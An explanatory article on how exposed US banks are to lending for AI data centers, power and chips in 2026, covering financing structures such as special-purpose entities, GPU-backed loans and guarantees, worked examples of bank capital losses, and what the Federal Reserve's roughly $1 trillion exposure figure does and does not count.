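# US bank exposure to AI infrastructure lending in 2026

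## Why are people asking how exposed banks are to AI?

US banks lend to the companies that are building the data centers, power supply and chips for artificial intelligence. A bank's *exposure* to one of these borrowers is the amount the bank could lose on it. In 2026 the size of that exposure became a public question. In *AI might be in its bubble phase. How exposed are banks?*, published in the trade newspaper American Banker on September 23, Place (2026) wrote that banks had lent "enormous sums" to technology companies and other businesses involved in the construction. Place warned that if the investments don't pay off, trouble at the banks could spread to the rest of the economy.

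Others had raised the matter earlier in the year. In late June the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, likened the rush into AI to the canal boom of the 1830s, the British railway boom of the 1840s and the internet boom of the late 1990s (Crosman 2026, *AI boom could cause the next economic crash, BIS warns*). Executives at Regions Financial, a regional bank based in Alabama, said by July that they were preparing for a slowdown in AI spending as they would for any other credit concentration, meaning many loans that depend on the same thing (Ni 2026, *How one bank is managing the risk that AI spending dries up*).

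In the autumn, the loans themselves showed signs of trouble. Mills (2026), in *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects*, reported in October that about $18 billion of bank loans for an Oracle data-center campus had become "stressed," a label investors use when they start to doubt full repayment. Jamie Dimon, who runs JPMorgan, the largest US bank, confirmed that it was tightening credit. In November, the Federal Reserve estimated the AI exposure of the largest US bank holding companies at close to $1 trillion. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout*, 20 of the 23 market contacts the Fed surveyed that autumn (87 percent) named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50 percent in the May survey. Not all of them were thinking of loans. 樊 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告*, notes that their answers also covered high share prices and AI-driven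 cyberattacks.

### Buildings, power and chips

An AI model runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once, and operators stack these in cabinets called racks. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, the Columbia economist Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) compares these racks with older ones. A rack of conventional servers drew perhaps 5 to 10 kilowatts, and air could cool it. A rack full of current GPUs can draw 80 to 120 kilowatts or more, so operators have to pipe liquid to the chips. A 200-megawatt data center campus holds roughly two thousand such racks and uses as much electricity as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes, nearly around the clock. It therefore needs its own substations and high-voltage lines, which can take years to connect.

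Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that such a campus costs about $8.2 billion: $2.2 billion for the building, $0.4 billion for the power connections, and $5.6 billion, about two-thirds of the total, for computing equipment. This split matters to lenders. In the Chicago Booth article *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*, Stefan Hepp, who teaches at the school, writes that a building with a good power connection can stay useful for decades, whereas faster GPUs displace the old ones every two or three years. He adds that nobody yet knows what a used GPU is worth.

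Several kinds of companies provide or borrow the money for AI infrastructure, and a bank's chance of being repaid depends on which kind owes it.

The largest companies involved are the *hyperscalers*, very large cloud-computing companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle. They build data centers for themselves and also rent space in other companies' buildings. Their landlords are often *data-center developers*, which put up a building, lease it out for many years and borrow against the rent. A *neocloud* is a smaller company that buys GPUs and rents out their computing power. CoreWeave is the best known. Its customers include hyperscalers, and Microsoft alone supplied about two-thirds of its 2025 revenue (Schmedders 2026, *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*). AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, at the end of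 the chain, use enormous amounts of computing power and mostly rent it.

Other companies involved do not work with AI models themselves. Utilities borrow to build power plants and lines. Sponsors of a large project often set up a *special-purpose entity*, a company that owns only that project and borrows against it, which keeps the project's debt separate from the sponsors' own. Private credit funds lend to many of these businesses and often borrow from banks to do it, so they are both competitors and customers of the banks.

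*当科技巨头成为“影子银行”* (冀, 2026) describes a complex at a former uranium-enrichment site in Ohio that is meant to hold 8 gigawatts of AI computing. SB Energy, a company in the Japanese SoftBank group, is paying for it, and OpenAI is the tenant. Nvidia, the leading maker of GPUs, supplies the chips and also backs the lease. A lender to a project like this has to assess at least three companies besides the borrower.

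### From profits to borrowing

Until recently, the biggest builders of AI infrastructure had little need to borrow. Through 2024, the largest technology companies paid for most of their capital spending (spending on long-lived things such as buildings and servers) with cash from their ordinary business. An investor quoted in Fortune's *AI data center boom sparks fears of glut amid lending frenzy* (2025) said technology giants would "write their own checks" because that was the fastest way to get ahead of rivals.

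The spending has since outgrown that cash. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the October forecasts of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft and puts their combined capital spending for 2026 at $720 billion to $740 billion. Third-quarter *free cash flow*, the cash a business generates minus its capital spending, was about −$33.5 billion at Amazon, −$9.1 billion at Alphabet and −$2.1 billion at Meta, according to 王 (2026) in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*. Microsoft's was positive, at about $18.6 billion.

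A single quarter's figures can be misleading. In that quarter, Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European fine and was building up a stock of chips to sell, while Microsoft spent less than planned partly because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. But figures for longer periods show the same pattern. Amazon's free cash flow fell from about $14.8 billion in the twelve months to September 2025 to negative $42.4 billion in the following twelve. The rating agency S&P expects the six largest cloud companies, among which it counts SpaceX, to have negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027 and to recover only around 2029. The companies are not necessarily in difficulty. They pay for a data center at the start and collect revenue from it for years afterwards, so a company that builds quickly will be short of cash for a while even if every project turns out well.

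Debt has covered much of the gap in the meantime. The five big hyperscalers sold an average of about $28 billion of bonds a year between 2020 and 2024. In 2025 they sold about $120 billion, and they passed that total in the first half of 2026 alone, according to the Chicago Booth article. Counting all kinds of borrowers, the Fed found more than $680 billion of new debt tied to advanced computing by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. The share of spending funded by debt is harder to determine. Mills said it was already a third, but that number is based on a Goldman Sachs forecast of what big technology companies will do in 2027.

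The hyperscalers' shortage of cash explains only part of the borrowing. Developers and neoclouds have borrowed from the start because they never had large profits to spend. When Van Nieuwerburgh wrote in March, OpenAI and Anthropic had no public credit rating and could not have supported financing on this scale alone, so they got their computing power through companies that could. A hyperscaler that could afford to build may still prefer to rent from a company that borrows, because that keeps most of the debt off its own books. *Building AI on credit*, a BIS study (Eren 2026), finds that a rising share of the spending relies on such off-balance-sheet arrangements and on long-term debt.

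Most of these sums are not bank loans. Bond funds, insurers and pension funds buy the bonds, and private credit funds make many of the riskier loans. The total amount of AI debt is therefore not enough to work out how exposed banks are.

### How a bank takes a loss

A bank's balance sheet lists its assets, such as loans that borrowers must repay, and its debts, such as deposits that customers can withdraw. *Capital* is the value of the assets minus the debts, and it belongs to the shareholders. It is the amount of value the assets can lose before they no longer cover the debts. Capital is not a reserve of cash, because the bank has already lent or invested it.

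The figures below describe an invented bank, in billions of dollars. It has lent $5 billion to AI-related borrowers (*drawn* credit) and promised them another $10 billion whenever they ask for it (*undrawn* credit).

| | At the start | Borrowers draw everything | Bank loses 9 | Bank loses 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and securities | 30 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Loans to AI-related borrowers | 5 | 15 | 6 | 3 |
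| Other loans | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| **Total assets** | **100** | **100** | **91** | **88** |
| Deposits | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Other borrowing | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Capital** | **10** | **10** | **1** | **−2** |
| *Promised but undrawn* | *10* | *0* | *0* | *0* |

This bank's $5 billion in loans understates its exposure, as the second column shows, because the totals leave out undrawn credit. Companies that run short of cash tend to use whatever credit they have, so the bank may have lent the full $15 billion just as its borrowers get into trouble.

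In the third column the borrowers default and the bank recovers $6 billion of its $15 billion. Its *loss given default*, the share it fails to get back, is 60 percent. Capital falls from $10 billion to $1 billion, while depositors are still owed exactly what they were owed before. In the last column the bank recovers only $3 billion. Now it owes $90 billion and owns $88 billion. It is insolvent: even if it sold everything at the value in its books, it could not repay everyone. (A bank can also fail sooner than this, if depositors withdraw their money faster than it can raise cash.)

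The table leaves out the bank's annual profits, which absorb losses before its capital does. US accounting rules require a bank to estimate, from the day it makes a loan, how much it is likely to lose over the loan's life. The bank records that estimate as a *provision*, an expense that lowers the year's profit and builds a reserve for bad loans. Suppose the invented bank earns $1.5 billion before provisions and expects to lose $1 billion. It still reports a pre-tax profit of $0.5 billion, and its capital does not shrink. Because provisions cover expected losses, trouble with borrowers usually appears first as a rise in provisions, well before anyone has defaulted.

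Supervisors also act before capital reaches zero. Their main measure is *common equity tier 1* (CET1) capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first, as a share of risk-weighted assets. Safe assets count for little in that total, and ordinary business loans count in full. US rules count most undrawn promises that run for more than a year at half their size. If the invented bank's promises are treated this way and its cash and securities count for nothing, it starts with $10 billion of capital against $75 billion of weighted assets, or 13.3 percent. When the borrowers draw their credit, the ratio falls to 12.5 percent, although the bank has lost no money. After the $9 billion loss, it is about 1.4 percent. The regulatory minimum is 4.5 percent, before extra buffers, so supervisors would normally have stepped in before the point shown in the last column.

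This example is deliberately harsh. The bank promised to lend one and a half times its capital to a single group of borrowers, who all borrowed the full amount and failed together. Whether any real bank comes close to this depends on the size of its loans, who owes them and what the bank can seize.

### When shares fall and when borrowers default

Talk of an AI "bubble" usually concerns share prices, but lenders lose money when a borrower stops paying, and share prices can fall without that happening. For example, a company might own a data center worth $10 billion and owe $7 billion on it, which is within the usual range for this kind of project. The shareholders' stake is the other $3 billion. If the data center's value drops to $8 billion, the shareholders lose two-thirds of their stake and the lenders lose nothing. If it drops to $5 billion, the shareholders have nothing left, and selling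 the data center would repay at most $5 billion of the debt. The lenders may still be repaid in full if the tenant keeps paying rent and the company keeps making its loan payments.

A hyperscaler's shares can fall much further than a heavily indebted company's before its lenders lose money, because its debts are small next to its market value. Alphabet's shares fell more than 12 percent on October 29, 2026, the day after it reported its results, but its lenders still had a claim on a company whose cloud business alone had just earned about $11 billion in a quarter. By Schmedders's figures, companies supplying the AI boom lost $4.2 trillion of share value from June to mid-November, several times more than all the AI exposure the Fed counted at the biggest US banks.

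Hepp tried to estimate how share losses and credit losses would compare in a severe downturn. In the stress test that the Chicago Booth article describes, AI-linked shares lose $10 trillion to $14 trillion, while lenders of all kinds lose $60 billion to $140 billion. That is about one dollar of credit losses for every 100 to 170 dollars of share losses. The ratio depends on Hepp's assumptions, and Hepp offers the fall in share prices as an illustration, without estimating how likely it is. The estimate also relies on Hepp's own guess of roughly $200 billion for private credit, a market with little public disclosure. Still, the estimate would have to be very far off for the two losses to be similar in size.

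A fall in a company's share price can still affect its loans. Some loans have shares as collateral, and when the shares fall the lender can demand more security or its money back. A falling share price also makes it harder for a company to raise new money, which is a serious problem if it planned to repay an old loan with a new one. During a selloff in October, CoreWeave's shares fell 15.5 percent and the yield on its debt rose above 15 percent, meaning investors wanted more than 15 cents a year for each dollar they lent. CoreWeave had not missed a payment, but borrowing at that rate could make an otherwise sound plan unaffordable.

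Schmedders, writing after AI stocks had rallied at the end of November, argued that the rebound had not reduced the debt risk, since so many of the deals depend on spending by the same few technology giants. Lenders can lose money even when a technology succeeds. The fiber-optic networks of the late 1990s became indispensable, as Hepp points out, but much of the financing behind their first owners did not survive.

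## How does bank money reach a data center?

Bank money reaches AI infrastructure through six main kinds of borrower, and the bank has a different claim on each.

| Borrower | What the bank can claim if payments stop | What normally repays the loan |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler | No particular asset, but a general claim on the whole company | Everything the company earns |
| Data-center developer | The site, the building and the lease | Rent, or new long-term debt once the building is finished |
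| Special-purpose entity | What the entity owns, and usually nothing of its sponsors' | Payments from one tenant or a few |
| Neocloud | GPUs and customer contracts | Fees for computing power |
| Private credit fund | The fund's own loans, or its investors' promises of cash | Payments from the fund's borrowers or investors |
| Utility | A general claim on the utility, or its plants and lines | Electricity bills |

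One campus can involve several of these at once. A developer may take a bank loan for the building while the tenant sells bonds to buy the chips and the local utility borrows for a substation.

### Loans to hyperscalers

A loan to a hyperscaler is the simplest of the six. With a *term loan*, the company receives the money and repays it by a set date. With a *revolving credit line*, the bank commits to lend up to a limit for several years, and the company can borrow, repay and borrow again within that limit. The company pays a small fee on the unused amount.

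When a bank lends directly to a company like Meta or Amazon, it normally takes no collateral and relies on the whole company for repayment. Meta's advertising revenue or Amazon's retail profits can repay a loan that paid for a data center nobody uses. The bank is therefore exposed to AI only to the extent that AI could damage the entire company.

Hyperscalers raise far more from bond investors than from banks. In the Chicago Booth article, Hepp counts about $520 billion of their unsecured bonds. A bank that arranges a bond sale earns a fee and passes the bonds on to investors. It may also provide a *bridge loan*, which funds the company until the sale closes. The revolving credit lines mostly serve as a reserve that may stay undrawn.

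### Construction loans

A developer usually comes to a bank with land, a plan for connecting it to the grid, and a lease that a tenant has signed before the building exists. The bank agrees to lend up to a maximum amount, and the developer draws the money in stages as contractors finish their work. The bank takes a mortgage on the site and an *assignment* of the lease, which lets it collect the rent itself if the developer defaults. No rent comes in during construction, so the developer often uses part of the loan to pay the interest until the tenant moves in.

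The tenant generally pays for the chips. Van Nieuwerburgh finds that hyperscalers put much of their own money into computing equipment, while outside lenders pay for buildings and power. Debt therefore covers a larger share of the cost of the buildings than the industry's overall figures suggest. Morgan Stanley expected debt to cover about 40 percent of the investment in AI data centers between 2025 and 2028, but Van Nieuwerburgh puts the share at 70 to 80 percent for the physical facilities.

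Once tenants start paying rent, the developer replaces the construction loan with longer-term debt. It may sell *asset-backed securities*, which are bonds repaid from the rent, or *commercial mortgage-backed securities*, which give investors a share in mortgages on the buildings. It uses the investors' money to repay the bank. Switch, a Nevada-based developer, filed a deed in March 2024 that allowed for up to $15 billion of asset-backed securities. By October 2025 it had sold about $3.5 billion of them, according to Mason (2026), who studied data-center loans for S&P Global.

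If investors do not want the bonds when the building is ready, the bank remains the lender for longer than it planned. A bank that expects to sell its loans also has less reason to check them carefully. Van Nieuwerburgh cites early research by Gete and Mercader that finds lenders are starting to make data-center mortgages in order to sell them.

Mason found that the average data-center loan in 2025 was $1.2 billion, while the median was $40 million, so a few very large loans account for most of the money lent. Banks usually divide the largest loans among themselves through *syndication*. Eleven lenders shared a $6.92 billion loan to the developer QTS in December 2025, and more than 25 banks joined two credit lines for Switch that later grew from a combined $5 billion to $10 billion. Mason's data also includes a $25 million mortgage on a property in Elk Grove Village, Illinois, a loan that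 a small bank could make alone.

Site ownership can also be unusual. In New Mexico, Doña Ana County is issuing industrial revenue bonds for a campus called Project Jupiter. The county owns the site and leases it back to the developers, apparently in part for tax reasons. A November 2025 deed shows a $4.5 billion credit line on the land.

### How much rent is enough?

Lenders to a finished building compare the rent with the loan payments. In a hypothetical $10 billion data center project, the developer puts in $2 billion and borrows $8 billion at 7 percent, the top of Van Nieuwerburgh's range for debt. The tenant's rent leaves $1 billion a year after the owner's running costs, such as insurance and maintenance.

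In the first year, the developer owes $560 million in interest and repays $200 million of the loan itself, for a total *debt service* of $760 million. Paying that amount every year would clear the loan in just under 20 years.

The *debt service coverage ratio* is the cash available for loan payments divided by the payments due in the same period:

$1,000 million ÷ $760 million = 1.32

At a ratio of 1.32, the developer's net rent could fall by 24 percent before it no longer covered the payments. Below 1, the developer would have to cover the shortfall from other sources or default. Loan agreements often set a minimum somewhat above 1 and bar the owner from taking cash out of the project if the ratio falls below it. In this example, the owner would otherwise keep $240 million a year, a 12 percent return on its $2 billion.

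A ratio of 1.32 protects the lender less here than it would on an apartment block. An apartment block that loses a tenth of its tenants loses roughly a tenth of its rent, but a data center with a single tenant tends to collect either all of its rent or none. The lender therefore also has to consider who the tenant is and how long the lease lasts. At the end of a ten-year lease, this developer would still owe about $5.2 billion, nearly two-thirds of the original loan, and repayment would depend on a renewal, a new tenant or a sale.

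### Using a stronger company's credit

Suppose the bank accepts 7 percent interest and a ratio of 1.32 because the tenant in the invented project is a hyperscaler. If a young AI company with no credit rating signed the same lease, the bank might want 9 percent and a ratio of 1.5. The $1 billion of net rent would then support payments of only $667 million a year. Over 20 years, those payments would repay a loan of about $6.1 billion. The developer would need $3.9 billion of its own money, almost twice as much as before.

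A developer with little money can borrow more, and more cheaply, if a financially strong company promises to pay. The most common form of that promise is a long lease. The bank then judges the tenant's ability to pay rather than the developer's, because the tenant's rent will repay the loan.

Under a *take-or-pay contract*, the customer agrees to pay for a certain amount of computing capacity whether or not it uses it, which gives the provider an income that a bank can lend against. Hepp points out that a ten-year contract offers little protection if the customer can cancel it after 90 days. The customer also usually owes nothing for capacity that the provider fails to deliver, so the lender is still exposed if the data center opens late.

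With a *residual value guarantee*, a company promises that an asset will be worth at least an agreed amount on a set date. Suppose the tenant leaves the hypothetical data center after ten years, when the developer owes $5.2 billion, and the building sells for only $4 billion. A guarantor that had promised $5.3 billion would pay the $1.3 billion difference, and the lenders would get all their money back. Many guarantees are capped, however. With a $1 billion cap, the sale and the guarantee would bring in $5 billion, and the lenders would lose about $0.2 billion.

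A strong company can guarantee a weaker project for years without paying anything. The Fed, quoted by Lichtenberg, notes that such promises support weaker projects "without having an immediate, direct effect on the balance sheets" of the big firms. In *How to Read an AI Headline*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found about $115 billion of guarantees and similar support for other companies in the filings of seven large technology companies in mid-2026, counting each at its maximum amount. Alphabet accounted for $51.4 billion, Broadcom for $29 billion and Meta for $28 billion. The $115 billion was about 4 percent of the seven companies' off-balance-sheet commitments, most of which were for their own future rent and orders.

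The total nearly doubled in August, when Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion at SB Energy's campus in Ohio. Nvidia pays only if the tenant becomes insolvent or misses a payment and doesn't later make it. The guarantee takes effect as each lease starts, and it shrinks over 20 years.

### Meta's campus in Louisiana

When a special-purpose entity borrows to finance a data center, a large technology company usually leases the data center from the entity or commits to buying computing capacity, and those payments repay the debt. The BIS has described this design, and Internet Policy Review's *Who governs AI infrastructure when its financing fails?* summarizes it. The best-known example of borrowing through a special-purpose entity is Hyperion, a data-center campus Meta is building in Richland Parish, Louisiana.

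Meta started the project as its sole owner. In October 2025, it announced a joint venture in which funds run by Blue Owl Capital, a private credit firm, would own 80 percent and Meta would keep 20 percent (Meta, 2025). The two would share about $27 billion of development costs, which cover the buildings and their long-lived power, cooling and network equipment, but not the chips.

Meta contributed land and half-finished construction to the venture. The Blue Owl funds put in about $7 billion in cash, and the venture paid Meta roughly $3 billion in cash. Van Nieuwerburgh gives a much lower price for Blue Owl's stake, about $2.5 billion. The difference may arise because Blue Owl borrowed part of what it contributed.

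An entity called Beignet then sold $27.3 billion of bonds that mature in 2049. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that debt makes up about 90 percent of the project's value. The comparable figure for Meta at the end of 2025 was 25 percent, or 4 percent with its shares valued at their market price. Yet S&P rated Beignet's bonds A+, one notch below Meta's own rating. A borrower with so much debt and only one property could not normally get such a rating, but Beignet did because of what Meta had promised.

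Meta's lease runs for four years from 2029, when the campus is due to open, and Meta can renew it four times, through 2049. If Meta does not renew, the owner tries to sell the part of the campus that Meta is leaving. If the sale brings in less than an agreed minimum, Meta pays the difference, up to a cap.

The guarantee lasts for the first 16 years of operations, which fits the lease dates. Meta has its last chance to leave after 16 years, and if it stays, it keeps paying rent until the bonds mature.

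Meta also took on much of the campus's construction risk. According to the investment blogger findvalue23, in *Study*, Meta must start paying rent in June 2029 even if construction is late, though it would get credits that the owner refunds gradually. Meta also pays any costs beyond 105 percent of the budget.

So the bondholders can expect money from Meta if it stays and, in most cases, if it leaves a campus that has lost value. But neither the future rent nor the guarantee appeared as a debt on Meta's balance sheet when Van Nieuwerburgh wrote in March. Meta recorded no debt for the guarantee because payments under it are "not probable," according to its filing, which Cape Fear Advisors quote. Van Nieuwerburgh objects that Meta is certain to owe either rent or a guarantee payment, but it would owe neither if it left and the campus sold for more than the minimum. Such a price seems unlikely,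 though, if Meta left because it had more computing capacity than it needed.

The arrangement pays investors a yield of 6.58 percent, at least one percentage point more than Van Nieuwerburgh thinks Meta would have paid on ordinary bonds. That adds more than $5 billion of interest over the life of the debt, which Meta will pay through its rent. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks Meta accepts the cost because investors value it as a fast-growing software company, and it does not want to look like an owner of heavy infrastructure. Meta also gets the right to walk away from part of the campus every four years, which an ordinary bond would not give it.

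Very little of Meta's financing needed to be bank lending. Morgan Stanley advised Meta and sold the bonds to investors, including the bond manager PIMCO. The investment firm BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of them, according to Fortune's *Meta's $27 billion bet turns AI compute into Wall Street's hottest new investment* (2025). A bank that arranges such a sale earns fees and need not keep the debt. But banks also lend directly to projects that depend on a single strong tenant, such as the campuses leased by Oracle that a $38 billion loan financed. In those cases, the banks initially bear the risk that the tenant fails.

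### Loans against chips

A neocloud needs money mainly for GPUs. In a typical deal, it signs a contract to supply computing power to a customer, borrows to buy the chips, and pledges the chips and the contract to the lender. It repays the loan with the customer's fees. Hepp estimates that neoclouds and similar companies have borrowed about $35 billion directly against GPUs and other assets.

Chips are difficult collateral because they lose value much faster than the building around them. Thompson writes in *Financing the Physical Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that power and cooling systems often last 10 to 15 years, while GPUs may be worth using for only three to seven. If a lender spreads repayment over 15 years, as it might for a building, it could still be owed money when nobody wants to buy the chips.

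Seizing the chips can be difficult too. They often sit in a building someone else owns, so the lender needs a *landlord waiver*, the landlord's agreement to let it enter and remove them. Strict security at data centers makes these waivers hard to negotiate. A borrower may also want to replace the chips before repaying the loan, which many loan agreements do not allow for.

Thompson thinks the price paid for GPUs may matter most, because a company may pay far more than usual during a shortage, while a lender that seizes the GPUs later gets only what a buyer will pay then. Thompson also says banks have become less interested in equipment loans because they have to hold more capital against some of them and can earn more from other services. Thompson works for Mitsubishi HC Capital America, a nonbank lender that competes for this business, so the claim about banks deserves some caution.

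Lenders worry less about the chips if someone has promised to pay for their use. In September 2025, Nvidia and CoreWeave signed an order with an initial value of $6.3 billion. Until April 13, 2032, Nvidia must buy any CoreWeave capacity that other customers do not (Reuters, *CoreWeave, Nvidia sign $6.3 billion cloud computing capacity order*, 2025).

Nvidia pays only for computing time that CoreWeave cannot sell elsewhere, so the agreement may cost it nothing in good times. Under an ordinary take-or-pay contract, it would owe the full fee every year. Hepp describes the deal as Nvidia underwriting the residual value of its own hardware, which turns GPUs into something a bank will lend against. Nvidia promised to buy computing time and did not guarantee the resale price of a chip, but a guaranteed buyer for a GPU's output still makes the GPU easier to lend against. The commitment is limited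 to $6.3 billion, or a little under $1 billion a year if spread evenly over the six and a half years.

Nvidia also bought $2 billion of CoreWeave's shares, and the two companies plan to use Nvidia's "financial strength" to secure land, power and buildings for more than 5 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, according to *CoreWeave $2 billion equity raise and collaboration framework with NVIDIA*, a notice from Davis Polk, the law firm that advised CoreWeave. 樊, citing the Fed's November study, reports that GPU makers often guarantee the value of chips used as collateral, and that the chip designers and hyperscalers behind these financings often invest in the borrowers as well. The Fed calls this "circular" financing because a supplier helps its customer find the money to buy its products.

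A larger deal in June 2026 had a similar structure. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone set up a special-purpose entity to borrow $35 billion, buy AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. Anthropic's lease payments repay the debt. If they stop, the entity sells the chips, and Broadcom, which makes them, has promised to cover any shortfall.

Because of that promise, the *senior* lenders, who are repaid first, charged an interest rate close to Broadcom's own. The *junior* lenders, who are repaid later, depend on the value of the chips. Hepp sees a weakness in the design, because Broadcom earns its money by making AI chips and would most likely have to pay when demand for them had collapsed. Hepp compares Broadcom to the insurers that guaranteed complex debt before the 2008 financial crisis and could not pay when that debt failed.

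The same objection applies to Nvidia's promises. If CoreWeave could not find customers for its GPUs, Nvidia would probably be selling fewer GPUs too. Nvidia is hugely profitable and could afford to pay $6.3 billion even in a bad year. It would have more trouble honoring its $105 billion guarantee in Ohio along with everything else it had promised.

### Loans to private credit funds

Banks also lend to private credit funds, which compete with them. Morgan Stanley, cited by Van Nieuwerburgh, projects that private credit will supply about $800 billion, or 70 percent, of the debt for AI data centers from 2025 to 2028. The funds also raise money from investors such as pension plans and insurers.

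A bank can lend to a fund against written promises from the fund's investors to provide cash when asked. These loans usually last only until the cash arrives. The bank can also lend against loans the fund has already made. It advances only part of their value, and if those loans deteriorate, it can usually demand repayment or refuse to lend more.

To see how this protects the bank, suppose a private credit fund, rather than a bank, made the $8 billion loan to the invented data center, using $3.2 billion from its investors and $4.8 billion borrowed from a bank. If the developer defaulted and the data center sold for $6 billion, the developer would lose its $2 billion. The fund would repay the bank in full and have $1.2 billion left for its investors. The bank would lose money only if the data center sold for less than $4.8 billion, which is less than half its cost.

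A real fund would hold many loans, so one failure would matter less. But that helps the bank only if the loans are unlikely to fail together. If most of them went to data centers whose tenants all depended on demand for AI, the fund would be much less diversified than it appeared from the number of loans.

A bank can also easily overlook this kind of exposure, because its records may show a loan to an investment fund without mentioning a data center. The consulting firm Oliver Wyman warns in *What happens if the AI bubble bursts?* that banks' AI exposure may be scattered across their corporate, real estate, infrastructure and fund-lending departments. The firm notes that in 2008, banks discovered they had far more at risk in US housing than their internal reports had suggested.

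### Loans to utilities

A utility that expands to serve a new data center normally borrows as a company, and all its customers repay the debt through their electricity bills, at rates state regulators approve. This gives its lenders a much broader source of income than a single tenant's rent.

The main difficulty is that a data center's tenant may leave before the utility has recovered its costs. A power plant can run for decades, while the data center's lease may end after 10 or 15 years. Some utilities therefore ask data centers to sign take-or-pay contracts, which commit them to a minimum electricity bill. If the data center closed anyway, regulators would decide how to split the remaining costs between other customers and the utility's shareholders. The utility's lenders would lose money only if customers and shareholders together could not cover the debt.

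When a private company builds a power plant for one campus, no households share the cost, so the plant's lenders depend on the same few companies as the data center's lenders. Delays in getting power can also affect the banks that finance the buildings. A grid connection can take years, so a bank with a construction loan on a finished data center may have to wait for a utility's work before the building can operate as planned and earn its full rent.

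## How much have US banks lent, and what do the figures count?

Nobody publishes a total for US bank lending to AI infrastructure. Banks report loans by type of borrower and collateral, and none of the standard categories is "AI." The closest official figure is in the Federal Reserve's Financial Stability Report of November 13, 2026, a twice-yearly review of the financial system's weak points.

### The Fed's $1 trillion

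The November report's section "Leverage in the Data Center Buildout" is the Fed's first close look at the subject. The closest thing Lichtenberg found in the previous five editions was a discussion of AI and algorithmic trading. The new section puts the largest US bank holding companies' exposure at "close to $1 trillion" across large technology firms, data-center developers, special-purpose entities for AI projects, private credit vehicles and utilities. A bank holding company is the parent of a bank and often owns other financial businesses, such as a securities dealer.

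Banks' claims on these groups can be very different. Suppose a bank has promised Microsoft a $1 billion credit line that Microsoft has never used, lent $1 billion to a developer for a half-finished data center, and lent $1 billion to a utility that is replacing old power lines. The bank could report $3 billion of exposure to groups on the Fed's list, but it has lent only $2 billion of that, and only the developer's loan pays for AI infrastructure.

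It is unclear how much of the Fed's $1 trillion resembles each of these three cases. "Exposure" normally includes undrawn credit and can also include bonds the bank owns and money a client owes it on derivatives. There is no public breakdown of the Fed's figure by type.

The share of the exposure that relates to AI is also uncertain. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) describes the borrowers as involved in financing "advanced computing," the Fed's term for AI data centers and the equipment inside them. If that is accurate, the Fed left out utilities and funds with no connection to AI. But a utility can serve one large data center and still borrow mainly for ordinary power lines. If the Fed counted everything such a utility owes, much of the exposure would have little to do with AI.

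A third unknown is whether the figure is measured before or after subtracting any protection the banks have bought against losses. Banks sometimes pay investors to bear part of the losses on loans that stay on the banks' books, an arrangement called a *synthetic risk transfer*. A bank that has done this could lose less than its gross exposure suggests.

The $1 trillion figure also leaves out data-center loans from smaller banks, because it covers only the largest bank holding companies. It is best treated as the total for a broader category of lending that includes most of the AI loans, not as a sum of AI loans or a firm upper limit on what US banks could lose.

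### What the other big numbers measure

News stories often print the $1 trillion next to several other totals from the same report. None of those measures bank lending.

The first is new debt tied to advanced computing, which had passed $680 billion by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. The 2026 figure covers only about ten months. At the same pace, the full-year total would be about $816 billion, more than six times the 2023 figure.

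According to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026), the Fed counted public deals and *Rule 144A* securities, which companies sell to large institutions without registering them for public sale. It excluded private placements under Section 4(a)(2) of the Securities Act, which a borrower typically negotiates directly with a few insurers or funds. The figure therefore omits part of the private credit market, and it would normally omit ordinary bank construction loans too.

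Other estimates of AI borrowing in 2026 differ by up to a factor of three, depending on which borrowers they include. EconoTimes reports a range of $228 billion to $296 billion for bonds from Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle alone. Adding other borrowers with strong credit ratings brings the total to about $368 billion. Estimates that also include *high-yield* bonds, which come from borrowers with weaker ratings, range from $570 billion to $680 billion.

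Technology firms with *investment-grade* ratings, meaning that rating agencies consider default unlikely, issued most of the debt in the Fed's count, according to 樊. Advanced computing's share of all investment-grade bonds from nonfinancial companies rose from less than 6 percent in 2023 to about 31 percent in 2026, but banks sell most of these bonds to other investors.

The second total is debt *outstanding*, the amount borrowers have not yet repaid, regardless of when they issued it. The Fed estimates that public debt tied to advanced computing exceeded $1.1 trillion in October. Very little of this debt has been through a downturn. About three-fifths of it is less than a year old, if this year's $680 billion is nearly all still outstanding and the two figures cover the same kinds of debt.

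A third total, of around $800 billion, is the balance-sheet debt of seven companies: Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. It includes borrowing unrelated to AI, such as for Broadcom's 2023 purchase of the software company VMware. EconoTimes writes that the debt had already passed $800 billion by the second quarter of 2026. But in a November 16 speech reported by Lichtenberg, Fed governor Michael Barr said the debt of the seven largest AI firms "is expected to exceed $800 billion before year's end." Barr's statement deserves more weight because it comes directly from the Fed, though he may have been using a slightly different measure.

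The largest figure, more than $3 trillion, covers promises that the same seven companies do not record as debt on their balance sheets. Over $1 trillion is for leases they have signed but not yet begun, and over $2 trillion is for take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees, described in the previous section. Barr called the total a "potential maximum nominal value."

*Nominal* means that the Fed added up future payments without discounting them. A company that owes $100 million a year in rent for 15 years has $1.5 billion of nominal commitments. A dollar due in 15 years is worth less than a dollar today, however. At a discount rate of 7 percent, the same payments have a present value of:

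$100 million × (1 − 1.07⁻¹⁵) ÷ 0.07 ≈ $911 million

In this example, the nominal figure is about 65 percent higher than the present value. Debt appears on a balance sheet at roughly the amount the company borrowed, excluding future interest. That is one reason the Fed warns that the commitments are "not directly comparable" with debt.

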